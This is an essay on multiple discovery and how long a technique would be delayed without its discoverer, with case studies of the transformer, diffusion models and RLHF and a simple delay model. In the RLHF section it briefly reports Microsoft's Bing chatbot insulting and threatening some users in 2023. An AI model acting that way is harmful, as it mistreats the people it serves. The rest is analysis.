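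The biologist Simon Conway Morris made a similar argument about evolution in reply to Stephen Jay Gould, who had held that a small change in the distant past would have produced completely different forms of life. According to Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), Conway Morris argued that accidents happen all the time but matter little, because any given problem has only a limited number of good solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved similar eyes separately. If engineering problems also have few good solutions, inventors who start in different places will end up with similar designs.

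The best evidence from human history comes from societies that had no contact with each other. Societies in the Americas developed farming and writing without help from Europe or Asia, so these inventions can't have depended on one lucky person. This strongly supports the idea that such discoveries happen eventually. It doesn't show that they happen at about the same time, since writing appeared in Mexico more than 2,000 years after it appeared in Mesopotamia.

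The gaps should be much shorter in machine learning, because thousands of researchers use the same few models, run them on the same kinds of chip and compare scores on the same benchmarks. When GPT-3 failed at arithmetic, for example, everyone with access to it could see this. Better scores bring publications, jobs and customers, so if one team gives up, others still have reason to continue. Many techniques that only one team discovered could therefore be forestalled multiples, meaning that other teams would have found them if the first had not published. Li and colleagues infer inevitability from citations, but the argument from shared problems and strong incentives is better because it explains why other teams should be close behind.

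### What philosophers mean by contingency

Hacking (2000), in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asked whether, if our results are correct, any successful investigation of the same subject would have to reach them too. He set out the case for each answer and deliberately left the question open. Kinzel, in *State of the field*, reports that Hacking elsewhere rated himself a 2 on a scale from 1 (a strong believer in inevitability) to 5 (a strong believer in contingency).

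Hacking's main example of the opposing view was Andrew Pickering's history of particle physics, which implies that an equally impressive physics could have developed without quarks. The physicist Steven Weinberg believed that research would reach the same final theory wherever it started. The philosopher Léna Soler added that the two sides really disagree only if the alternative science would be as successful as ours, incompatible with it, and still different in the long run. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* asks whether aliens' science, if as successful as ours, would look like ours.

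This debate is mostly about the final form of science, so it has little bearing on whether a technique would have arrived in the same year. Someone could agree with Weinberg about the final theory and still think that one laboratory brought a discovery forward by a decade. Weinberg accepted that particle physics could stop if governments no longer paid for it. Kinzel points out that most claims of inevitability likewise depend on conditions, such as working institutions or reliable methods. For a machine learning technique, it is useful to ask which conditions the claim needs, because "inevitable given GPT-3 and everything published up to 2022" is a much weaker claim than "inevitable".

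Darwin and Wallace famously both discovered natural selection, but the historian Peter Bowler argues that biology would have taken another course if Darwin had never written *On the Origin of Species*. In his view, biologists of the late nineteenth century would still have believed in evolution, but mostly as progress towards a goal, without natural selection. Bowler may be wrong about this. But his argument shows how an idea could be discovered twice and still not be certain to catch on, since Wallace could have had the idea and published a short paper that persuaded far fewer people than Darwin's book did.

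The usual reply to such stories is a demand to produce the alternative science, which Hacking called "put up or shut up". Historians have tried. Some, for instance, argue that chemists could have learned more by keeping the idea of phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off. A sceptic can answer that chemists dropped phlogiston for good reasons, or that keeping it would have produced nothing. Kinzel concludes that either side can reject whatever evidence the other collects.

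Narrower questions about inevitability may be easier to settle. Joseph Martin argues in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) that contingency isn't a single quantity, because people can consider different parts of science contingent, and contingent on different things. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, recommends asking about particular results instead of science as a whole.

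### Scientists who lost touch with each other

Cases in which two groups of scientists lost contact serve as rough experiments. If any competent scientist would inevitably make the same discoveries, the two groups should keep finding much the same things.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split that began in 1914 between scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its partners. They measured delays in journal delivery using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s, because Allied scientists had organised a boycott that lasted until 1926. The share of citations that went to recent work from the other side fell by about 85%. Citations to the other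 side's pre-war work didn't fall in the same way, so the drop was probably because scientists hadn't seen the new papers, rather than because they refused to cite an enemy.

They then used software that recognises related words to compare the titles of papers from the two sides. Titles from opposite sides became less similar by half a standard deviation, relative to titles from the same country. Clancy, who treats this as evidence about rediscovery, notes that the gap widened each year during the war, then stopped growing but never fully closed. So the two groups' research diverged within a few years instead of leading to the same discoveries in parallel.

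Titles show what people worked on, though, not what they found. Two groups could spend most of their time on different subjects and still both make the few discoveries that mattered most. The war itself also pushed some research in new directions. Productivity is perhaps better evidence. American biochemists had relied on the best work from the other side, while American biologists had relied on work from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. If the missing German results had been easy to reproduce, losing access to them should have reduced the biochemists' output much less.

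Soviet and American mathematicians were isolated from each other for far longer. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how the Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad and required mathematicians to get special permission to publish outside the country. By the late 1980s, the two countries concentrated on very different fields. American mathematicians published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 times as many as the Americans on integral equations and only 0.06 times as many on statistics.

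Borjas and Doran attribute much of the difference between Soviet and American mathematics to individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted Vladimir Arnold as a teenager, and the United States did much less work in their areas than its size would suggest. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the study of manifolds in America, and the Soviet Union never caught up because it had no "chance originator" of its own. Some of the differences have other explanations. Soviet universities were short of computers, and a mathematician who knew both countries told them that statistics was politically dangerous there because it meant handling sensitive data.

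When contact resumed, American mathematicians found a good deal of Soviet work that they didn't already have. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. After 1990 the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and the share that went to papers written before the collapse rose to about 40% above its earlier trend. Americans would have had little reason to look up old Soviet papers if they had already proved the same theorems, though some of those citations may have been a courtesy to new colleagues.

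In some well-known cases, however, Soviet and Western researchers made the same discovery separately. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, showed that a particular logic problem is as hard as any in a very large class of search problems. Leonid Levin published much the same result in Moscow in 1973, and computer scientists now call it the Cook–Levin theorem. Leonid Kantorovich worked out the basic ideas of linear programming in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed them again in America in 1947. Borjas and Doran also mention that NASA announced a new radiation belt around the Earth in January 1962, although Soviet rockets had found it in 1959 and English translations of the Soviet reports had already come out.

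These examples fit Clancy's view that important ideas have backup discoverers and most others don't. But they come from memory and from textbooks, which favour famous duplicates, as Ogburn and Thomas's list did. Clancy suggests a better test, which is to count how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart.

### Discoveries that nobody repeated

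Lists of multiples leave out singletons, so people have to propose singletons one by one. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 is a popular candidate. Engineers at Bell Labs had taken first steps in the 1920s, and over the next 20 years nobody seems to have come much closer to Shannon's main ideas.

One of his results gives the greatest rate at which a noisy line can carry information reliably:

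*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*)

Here *W* is the range of frequencies the line can carry, *P* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as its noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that a suitable code can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below the capacity *C*, and that no code can do this above it.

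The formula was not a singleton, since Shannon wrote in a 1949 paper that several others had independently developed similar formulas, though with somewhat different interpretations. He named Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan. The proof about codes is a much better candidate, because none of the three is known to have had it. Whether information theory counts as a multiple or a singleton therefore depends on which part of it one means. People who doubt that it was a singleton also point out that engineers accepted it quickly, which suggests they were ready for it. That's reasonable, but understanding an idea is usually much easier than having it, so engineers could have been ready to accept the theory without being close to discovering it.

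Einstein later wrote that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905, and Lorentz and Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. General relativity, his theory of gravity, seems much less likely to have come from anyone else so soon.

Discoveries that disappeared from view, as Mendel's did, are a cleaner test of inevitability. When Évariste Galois died in a duel in 1832, he left a new way to tell which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. His papers weren't published until 1846, and in those 14 years nobody published an equivalent theory, although good mathematicians were working on related questions. But historians know only about the lost results that someone later recovered, so the known gaps probably make rediscovery look quicker than it is.

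### Teams that read the same papers

Einstein and the mathematician David Hilbert reached the equations of general relativity within days of each other in November 1915, but their work was not fully independent. Hilbert was building on ideas that Einstein had been publishing since 1907, and had heard him lecture on them that summer. If Einstein had fallen ill in October 1915, Hilbert might well have produced the equations, but he could not have done so without Einstein's earlier work on gravity.

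Measure for Measure makes the general point that researchers can work independently of each other but still depend on what their whole field already knows, and that people with the same background knowledge will naturally reach the same results. We should therefore expect multiple discoveries whether or not the field could have gone another way.

The answer to "What if this paper hadn't appeared?" therefore depends on exactly what someone imagines removing. The question could mean that one group of authors took up another subject, or that groups like theirs had stopped publishing. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) gives the example of a barometer, which has the same ambiguity. If the reading had dropped because the air pressure fell, there would have been a storm, but not if someone had pushed the needle down with a finger.

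Losing one group that might discover a method can matter much less than losing the earlier work that all the groups build on. Suppose three groups read a paper about method A, and each then has an independent 60% chance of finding method B within a year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. With only two groups, it is still 84%. If nobody had published method A and each of the three groups had only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one finds B would drop to about 14%. If all three groups did publish method B, their papers would suggest that the field could have done without any one group, but not that it could have done without method A.

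Three groups independently arrived at flow matching in 2022, after diffusion models had been published. The loss of any one group would have made little difference, but their agreement doesn't show how soon they would have found the technique if the work on diffusion models had not been published.

### How close was anyone else to the transformer?

In 2017 the best translation systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. As *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains, these networks were slow because they can't process the fiftieth word until they have finished the first 49. Most of the systems also used attention, which let them look back at the relevant words of the original sentence while writing the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. In its design,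 the transformer, the words of a sentence also attend to each other, and training can process them all at once.

Many people wanted an alternative to recurrent networks. In an interview for The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Noam Shazeer explains that modern chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly, which made LSTMs, the usual recurrent networks, frustrating to use. He also remembers overhearing colleagues in a hallway who wanted to replace them. Other laboratories had similar chips, so they had the same reason to look for a replacement.

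Several groups had developed parts of the transformer's design before it was published. In 2016, a Google team that included Jakob Uszkoreit, later one of the transformer's inventors, used attention without recurrence to compare pairs of sentences. Researchers in Montreal and at IBM published a form of self-attention in March 2017, but put it on top of a recurrent network. The closest rival was a translation system without recurrence that Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook posted on 8 May 2017, five weeks before the transformer paper. It used ordinary attention together with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 25.2 and the transformer scored 28.4.

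The two systems had the same purpose but different mechanisms. They are good evidence that somebody would have replaced recurrent networks for translation in 2017, but much weaker evidence that somebody outside Google would have done it with attention alone. No other group is known to have published the full design independently. The design may have been a forestalled multiple, but showing that would require an abandoned draft or half-finished code from another laboratory.

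There is also some evidence about whether the transformer's form was inevitable. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a simplified kind of transformer attention is mathematically equivalent to a method Schmidhuber had published in the early 1990s. Part of the mechanism had therefore appeared about 25 years before the transformer, when computers were far too slow for it to be of much use. Believers in contingency can also produce an alternative more easily here than in physics, because building a rival design takes months rather than a whole alternative history. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba, which handles text without attention. Their largest version, with about 3 billion parameters, did as well as transformers twice its size. The transformer was therefore not the only design that could have worked, but Gu and Dao had the benefit of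 six years of research on transformers, and Mamba's success doesn't show that anyone could have built it in 2017.

### Why diffusion models waited until 2020

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a Stanford researcher interested in the physics of spreading fluids, published the method with colleagues in 2015. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) describes how the training program repeatedly adds a little noise to an image until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo each step. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and works backwards.

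The idea attracted little interest. Generative adversarial networks had appeared a year earlier and made better pictures much faster, though they were hard to train and tended to produce only some of the kinds of image in their training data. Sohl-Dickstein remembers squinting at one of his early results and thinking that a coloured blob looked like a truck.

In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser Stefano Ermon published a method that started from a different question, namely which small changes would make a noisy image more probable. To answer it, they trained a network to estimate the slope of log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image *x*. Song told Quanta Magazine that he hadn't heard of diffusion models until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after the paper came out.

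The two methods are very close, as a single pixel shows. Let its true brightness be *x*₀, and add noise of size *σ* multiplied by a random number *ε*, so that *x* = *x*₀ + *σε*. For the usual bell-shaped noise, the slope is

−(*x* − *x*₀)/*σ*² = −*ε*/*σ*

If *x*₀ is 100, *σ* is 20 and *ε* is 1.5, the noisy pixel has a brightness of 130 and the slope is −0.075. The slope is negative because a darker pixel would be more probable, and removing the noise would also make the pixel darker. A network that can estimate the noise can therefore estimate the slope, and vice versa. A real network doesn't know *x*₀, so it learns an average over all the images that could have produced the noisy one. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) cites the later work that unified the two approaches.

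This was a real multiple discovery, with a similar mechanism, the same purpose and, by Song's account, no knowledge of the earlier work. The four-year gap makes it good evidence that someone would have found the method eventually. The case also shows that people who could use a published technique may not hear of it, even at the same university.

Jonathan Ho, who had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley, saw the connection between the two lines of work and combined them in June 2020. Ho told Quanta Magazine that he knew the model had to make great-looking images to get people's attention. By one common measure, the model's images matched or beat those of every competing method. Wojtowytsch (2026), in *Diffusion models*, traces some of the mathematics back to the 1980s and credits the method's popularity to a different 2020 paper, by Song, Sohl-Dickstein and others.

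Some of the ingredients weren't ready in 2015. Ho's network used a 2017 design for processing images, and took self-attention and a way of encoding the step number from the transformer. A researcher in 2016 would have had weaker networks and slower chips. But the basic method was public, and by 2018 a determined group could probably have made much better pictures than those of 2015. Few people tried, because the early results gave them little reason to think it was worth the effort.

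By 2020, unlike in 2016, there was a second group that could have taken over the work. On 16 June, three days before Ho and his colleagues posted their paper, Song and Ermon posted an improved version of their own method that could produce much larger images. If Ho had been working on something else that summer, Song and Ermon would still have been making rapid progress on nearly the same technique.

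## How long a missing contributor would delay a technique

Without Ho, Song and Ermon would probably have developed the technique within months, but that is a judgement about one case. To estimate delays in general, we need a model of how research groups make discoveries. Even a very simple model shows that the gap between two papers is a poor guide to how long the field would have waited if the first had never appeared.

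### Five groups looking for one technique

Suppose that *n* groups could find a technique, and that each has a discovery rate of *λ* a year. This means that in any short period, a group's chance of success is *λ* times the length of the period, however long it has already been trying. The combined rate is *nλ*, and the average time until one of the groups succeeds is

1/(*nλ*)

For five groups with a rate of 0.2 a year each, this is one year.

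Now remove one group at random. The other four have a combined rate of 0.8 a year, so the technique takes 1.25 years on average and arrives three months later than it would have with all five. In general, the delay is

1/((*n* − 1)*λ*) − 1/(*nλ*) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)*λ*)

The delay is much longer if the missing group is the one that would have come first. When that group succeeds, the other four have found nothing, and in this model their past effort doesn't bring them any closer. They still face the full average wait for four groups:

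1/((*n* − 1)*λ*)

Losing the group that would have succeeded first delays the technique by 1.25 years, or 15 months. This is consistent with an average delay of three months from losing a random group. A random group has a one in five chance of being first, and its absence otherwise causes no delay, so the average is a fifth of 15 months.

A group deciding whether to start work on a technique, with no reason to think it is ahead, should expect to bring the technique forward by three months. Once a group has published a technique, the estimated delay had that group not existed is 15 months. The second figure is the relevant one for most arguments about a technique, because they take place after publication.

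The delay also varies widely around the average. The remaining four groups would need less than about ten months half the time, but more than three years about one time in eleven.

If several groups drop out, the total delay is longer than the sum of their separate delays. Losing one random group delays the technique by three months, but losing four delays it by four years, because the remaining group would need five years on average and all five together would need one. Each of the four could still correctly say that its own work makes only three months' difference. Conjecture warned of something similar in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, writing that if every alignment researcher excused their work on these grounds, the small accelerations would quickly add up.

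### Why published pairs make the wait look short

Nobody knows *λ* for a real technique, but we can measure the gaps between papers from their dates. In the model, the average gap between the first and second discovery is 15 months, the same as the delay from losing the first group. So it might seem that we could estimate the delay by averaging the gaps between pairs of papers.

The trouble is that people mostly notice the short gaps. If a second group publishes the same method three years after the first, readers will assume that it knew of the earlier work, and they will usually be right. Suppose people count two papers as a multiple only if they appeared within a cut-off of *c* months. If the true average wait is *w* months, the average gap among the pairs they notice is

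*w* − *c*/(e^(*c*/*w*) − 1)

With a true wait of 15 months and a cut-off of six months, this comes to 2.8 months. Other true waits give almost the same result.

| True average wait | Discoveries with a second discoverer within six months | Average gap among those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 2.1 months |
| 15 months | 33% | 2.8 months |
| 5 years | 10% | 3.0 months |
| 20 years | 2% | 3.0 months |

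Someone who averaged the gaps would conclude that the field was about three months behind, whether the true figure was 15 months or 20 years. The middle column is much more informative, but filling it in for a real field requires counting the discoveries that nobody repeated, which nobody has done for machine learning.

A single pair is even weaker evidence. The two papers on variational autoencoders came out 27 days apart. Even if we had picked that pair at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait would run from about a week to almost three years. A gap that short is quite likely if the average wait is a month, but it can also happen by luck if the average is much longer.

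### What the model leaves out

Some groups are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose one group has a rate of 0.6 a year and the other four have 0.1 each, keeping the total at 1. The strong group comes first 60% of the time, and without it the others need two and a half years on average. If a weaker group comes first, the rest need only about 13 months on average. Losing whichever group came first therefore delays the technique by an average of 23 months, compared with 15 if all five groups had equal rates. Computing power and access to strong models are very unevenly spread in machine learning, so this correction could be large for techniques that are expensive to try.

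The model also leaves out unfinished work, and including it would shorten the estimated delay. Most projects take months, so a rival group may have nearly finished its experiments when the first paper appears. Without that paper, the technique might then have arrived perhaps four weeks later, even if a group starting from nothing would have needed a year. Rival groups were probably this close to finishing in the cases of captioning systems and flow matching. Old code, drafts and internal messages would be better evidence of this than publication dates.

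The measured gap between a technique's first and second discovery makes the wait without the first discoverer look too short, because publication changes what rivals do. In machine learning, rivals may hear of a result within a day, and those who then abandon their own work create forestalled multiples. If rivals drop any project that is more than two months from completion, no gap longer than two months will appear in the record. Rivals who carry on can use what they've just read, as the companies that followed o1 did, which shortens the remaining gaps. Counting how many discoveries had a second discoverer can instead make the wait look too long, because abandoned projects leave no paper and the count misses the people who were working on them.

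The largest error probably comes from assuming a constant rate. New base models can turn a technique from nearly useless to obvious, and AI systems that do research would raise every group's rate at once. Suppose each of five groups has a rate of only 0.02 a year until a better base model comes out in three years, and a rate of 2 a year afterwards. If one group happens to find the technique today and we remove that group, the other four will take about 33 months on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the base model. If the first group succeeds only after the release, removing it delays the technique by about six weeks.

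Losing one contributor could delay the same technique, with the same rivals, by almost three years or by a few weeks, depending on when that person would have found it. Someone who finds it early, with tools that barely work, brings the discovery forward much more than someone who finds it in the rush after a better model is released. The early discovery may be worth less, though, since few people can use it until that model arrives. The players who got GPT-3 to reason in steps were late discoverers in this sense, because they noticed the trick within weeks of getting a suitable model.

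### Clancy's twenty-year calculation

Clancy applies the same kind of model to science in general. He starts from the 2–3% chance that a rival will finish a typical project first, and assumes that the project takes a year. Then he imagines that the original researcher gives up. If the chance *p* that somebody else publishes the result stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has done so after *t* years is

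(1 − *p*)ᵗ

By this estimate, 67% of ordinary results would still be missing after 20 years if *p* = 2%, and 54% if *p* = 3%.

Clancy thinks the share of results still missing after 20 years could be even higher. If a project takes two years and the 2–3% risk covers the whole project, 74–82% would be missing. The rate of patent disputes suggests a much lower chance of a rival, and at 0.1% a year, 98% would be missing. Rejected patent applications suggest that other people reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions in a decade, or about 0.8% a year. That would leave 85% missing, although Clancy hesitates to put much weight on this number.

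For important ideas, he tries a rate of 10% a year, which would leave only 12% still missing after 20 years. He concludes that the main trunk of knowledge has a lot of redundancy but its branches and twigs do not. But the 10% is an illustration, and no study has measured the actual rate.

Even 10% a year is far too low to support the claim that a technique was months away. At that rate, half of such ideas would reappear within about six and a half years, and at 2.5%, within 27 years. For half to reappear within six months, the remaining researchers would need a 75% chance of success each year. The four remaining groups in the five-group example have a 55% chance, which is already much more optimistic than anything in Clancy's calculation. Rates that high are quite plausible for captioning in late 2014, but anyone who claims them for another technique has to explain why it was so much easier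 to find than a typical important idea.

Clancy mentions two weaknesses in the calculation. The yearly chance of rediscovery may rise as a field fills in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. The chance also differs between ideas. Suppose a tenth of ideas, the prominent ones, have a 20% chance a year and the rest have 0.5%. The average is still about 2.5%, but 82% of all ideas would be missing after 20 years, compared with 61% if they all had the average chance. Almost all the prominent ideas would have reappeared by then, but only about one in ten of the others.

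Soviet mathematics offers a rough check on Clancy's figures. Taken literally, they imply that if American and Soviet mathematicians had no contact, the Americans would have been unaware of most Soviet work. Yet Clancy notes that when the Soviet work became available, American mathematicians' total output and the citations their work received didn't change much. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached the Americans, or perhaps the Americans had found them independently. Either explanation would fit a high rate of independent discovery for important ideas, but output and citations may also have changed little because new work can take a long time to make a field more productive.

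### Scientists who died early

A scientist's early death is usually unrelated to how ready the field was for a discovery, so it can help show the effect of losing a contributor. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing their co-authors with similar researchers whose collaborators had lived. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar subjects to the dead scientist, but working in the same building made little difference. This suggests that losing the scientist's ideas mattered more than losing daily contact or shared equipment.

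Losing a collaborator seems to hurt inventors more. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), found that when an inventor died early, the co-inventors' citation-weighted patent output was about 15% lower eight years later. Fabian Waldinger, however, found no clear drop in output among scientists who stayed in German departments after the Nazi government dismissed their colleagues in the 1930s. The three results don't really conflict, because sharing a department is a much looser connection than writing papers or inventing things together.

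Other researchers may also move into a missing contributor's area. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the research areas of 452 leading life scientists who had died early. Former collaborators published less in those areas afterwards, while outsiders who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists while they were alive.

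The delay model assumes that the remaining groups keep working at the same rate after one disappears. The studies of early deaths show that when a researcher is lost, collaborators can publish less and outsiders can publish more. If discovery rates changed by the same percentages, a 6% drop would lengthen the 15-month wait to about 16 months, and an 8% rise would shorten it to about 14. These changes are small compared with the errors from selecting short gaps or ignoring a new base model.

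None of these studies directly measured how long it took someone else to make a missing scientist's discovery. They counted other people's papers and patents, and researchers in a field can publish as much as before without finding what the dead scientist would have found. The outsiders used different sources, which suggests that they often found something else. A direct test would identify each scientist's unfinished projects from grant applications and notebooks, and record when anybody completed them.

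### Would someone else have built RLHF?

The dispute over delay has been sharpest for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used this method for WebGPT and later for ChatGPT. A reward model learns which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well with it. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*A and *r*B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

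1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

so a one-point lead means a 73% chance.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in January 2023, Christiano explains that he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought safety researchers needed a basic solution in place before they could make progress on harder problems. Critics objected that RLHF had hastened dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. *What just happened?* argues more broadly that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the past decade. Christiano replied partly that other people would have used RLHF anyway, since it became more valuable as models improved, which made its use "increasingly overdetermined". He also thought that imitation learning, which means fine-tuning a model on good examples, worked nearly as well.

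Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in that time except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The gap was actually two and a half years, from May 2020 to November 2022. The longer gap doesn't strengthen Habryka's argument, because DeepMind used the method during that time. In March 2022 it published results for GopherCite, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on people's preferences. In September it published Sparrow, a chatbot trained in a similar way.

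DeepMind is not an independent case either. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly wrote the 2017 paper that showed the method working with deep neural networks. According to Christiano, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models, and later left for DeepMind. Irving then co-wrote the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. Several of the people using RLHF at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind before ChatGPT had therefore worked on it together, so its use at three companies is weak evidence of what would have happened without that original group.

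Better evidence of independent work comes from universities. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, mostly at Heidelberg, trained a model on human ratings of translations and used its scores to improve a translation system by reinforcement learning. In early September 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues, mainly in Darmstadt, did much the same for summaries, using about 2,500 that people had rated. OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models, which also included summaries, came out later that month. The Darmstadt and OpenAI papers used closely matching methods for overlapping purposes, and they appeared too close together for either to have prompted the other. But both groups could have read the 2017 paper, so the match shows only that applying its idea to text was easy to think of.

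Several people therefore discovered the idea of RLHF for text, but its use in large general-purpose models spread mainly through a few people. Habryka's argument is about this second stage. By the time GPT-3 appeared, anyone could read how OpenAI had trained a language model on human preferences, yet most companies still didn't do it. If they were slow to adopt a published method, they would presumably have been even slower to develop it on their own.

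Christiano's account also suggests that the method was far from inevitable at first. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried the method on language models that used LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before transformers, and the results weren't promising enough to scale up. He had planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team didn't complete its first such project until 2019. A rival would have needed to believe in the method as firmly as he did and tolerate similar delays.

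But the failed prototype also supports his argument that RLHF became more likely over time. In terms of the model, the discovery rate was low while language models were weak, and rose as they improved. He told Habryka that OpenAI had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that somebody else would have done it once it was. Companies did adopt RLHF quickly after ChatGPT, but that doesn't show when they would have tried it otherwise, because they had already seen how popular a product trained with it could be.

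Christiano also argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without him. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman worked at the same company and also cared about safety, and said unconnected teams elsewhere would be better evidence. Both points are reasonable because they concern different losses. Schulman would have been an obvious replacement if OpenAI had lost only Christiano's team, but he might have joined the other safety researchers if they had all worked on something else.

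#### Could something else have done the same job?

The delay matters less if another method would have served the same purpose. OpenAI fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, on examples and trained another, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano compared the two and thought the improvement was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT became popular because ordinary people could easily talk to it and hadn't realised how good language models already were. In his view, it would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead.

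The WebGPT results suggest the same, since reinforcement learning improved only modestly on imitation alone. Fine-tuning on instructions was also clearly a case of multiple discovery. Google's FLAN appeared in September 2021, and T0, from a large collaboration organised by Hugging Face, followed in October. Both groups fine-tuned models on many tasks written as instructions, a few months before OpenAI published its work on following instructions with RLHF.

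The comparison between the two versions of GPT-3.5 doesn't fully isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from other uses of human feedback. Text-davinci-002 hadn't gone through reinforcement learning, but it had already learned from human feedback because OpenAI's training examples for it included model answers that human raters had given top marks. Habryka also thought that good examples would be much harder to collect for some purposes, such as stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had made earlier chatbots fail. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this depended on an unconfirmed guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

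On this evidence, models that followed instructions would probably have arrived at about the same time without the original RLHF group, since other groups had published ways to make them. Large-scale RLHF itself could easily have come a year or two later. The evidence therefore favors Christiano's view on instruction following but Habryka's on RLHF as a method.

### Does a head start compound?

Conjecture made a further objection to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that even if RLHF would have come eventually, a small step taken slightly early can have large effects later, because progress builds on itself. It illustrated this with a graph of two exponential curves, in which the one given a small boost near the beginning pulled further and further ahead.

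Rohin Shah replied in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that with exponential growth, there is nothing to gain from thinking about compounding. He wrote the growth as

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

where *C* is the level of capability and *k* is the growth rate. The solution is *C* = *C*₀e^(*kt*). If a new technique raises *C* by a fraction *a*, the field reaches every later level earlier by

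ln(1 + *a*)/*k*

A technique saves exactly as much time as the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain without it. The time saved in reaching a later level of performance is the same however far away that level is.

For example, suppose capability doubles every year and a technique raises it by 5%. The field is then about 26 days ahead. Ten years later it is still 5% and 26 days ahead, although the 5% is more than 1,000 times as large in absolute terms. Conjecture was therefore right that the capability curves with and without the technique move apart vertically. But the horizontal distance between them stays the same, and that distance determines how much sooner the field reaches the capability a later technique needs.

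Shah also noted that the "small" boost in Conjecture's graph brought the final date forward by a third to a half of the remaining time. To have that effect, a technique would have to contribute as much as everyone else combined over that period. Another commenter calculated that the boost was about a doubling.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration and gave an example with money. If a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment now, and this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12.4 billion in ten years. But if total investment started at $100 billion and grew at the same rate, it would reach $619 billion. The extra money would still be 2% of the total, and investment would still be about 40 days ahead of where it would have been. Shah asked why Conjecture was measuring value in dollars, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount whenever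 somebody made it.

Shah's rule holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the present level of capability, because a field that jumps to a higher level continues along the path it would have followed anyway. This includes hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with capability. One commenter thought that compounding might matter more in that case, and early gains do save more time. If growth follows d*C*/d*t* = *kC*² and capability would reach infinity in 20 years, a 5% gain today brings that date forward by about 11 months, while the same gain with two years left brings it forward by only five weeks. But the rest of the field would also have needed 11 months to make that 5% gain today, because progress is slower now than it will be later.

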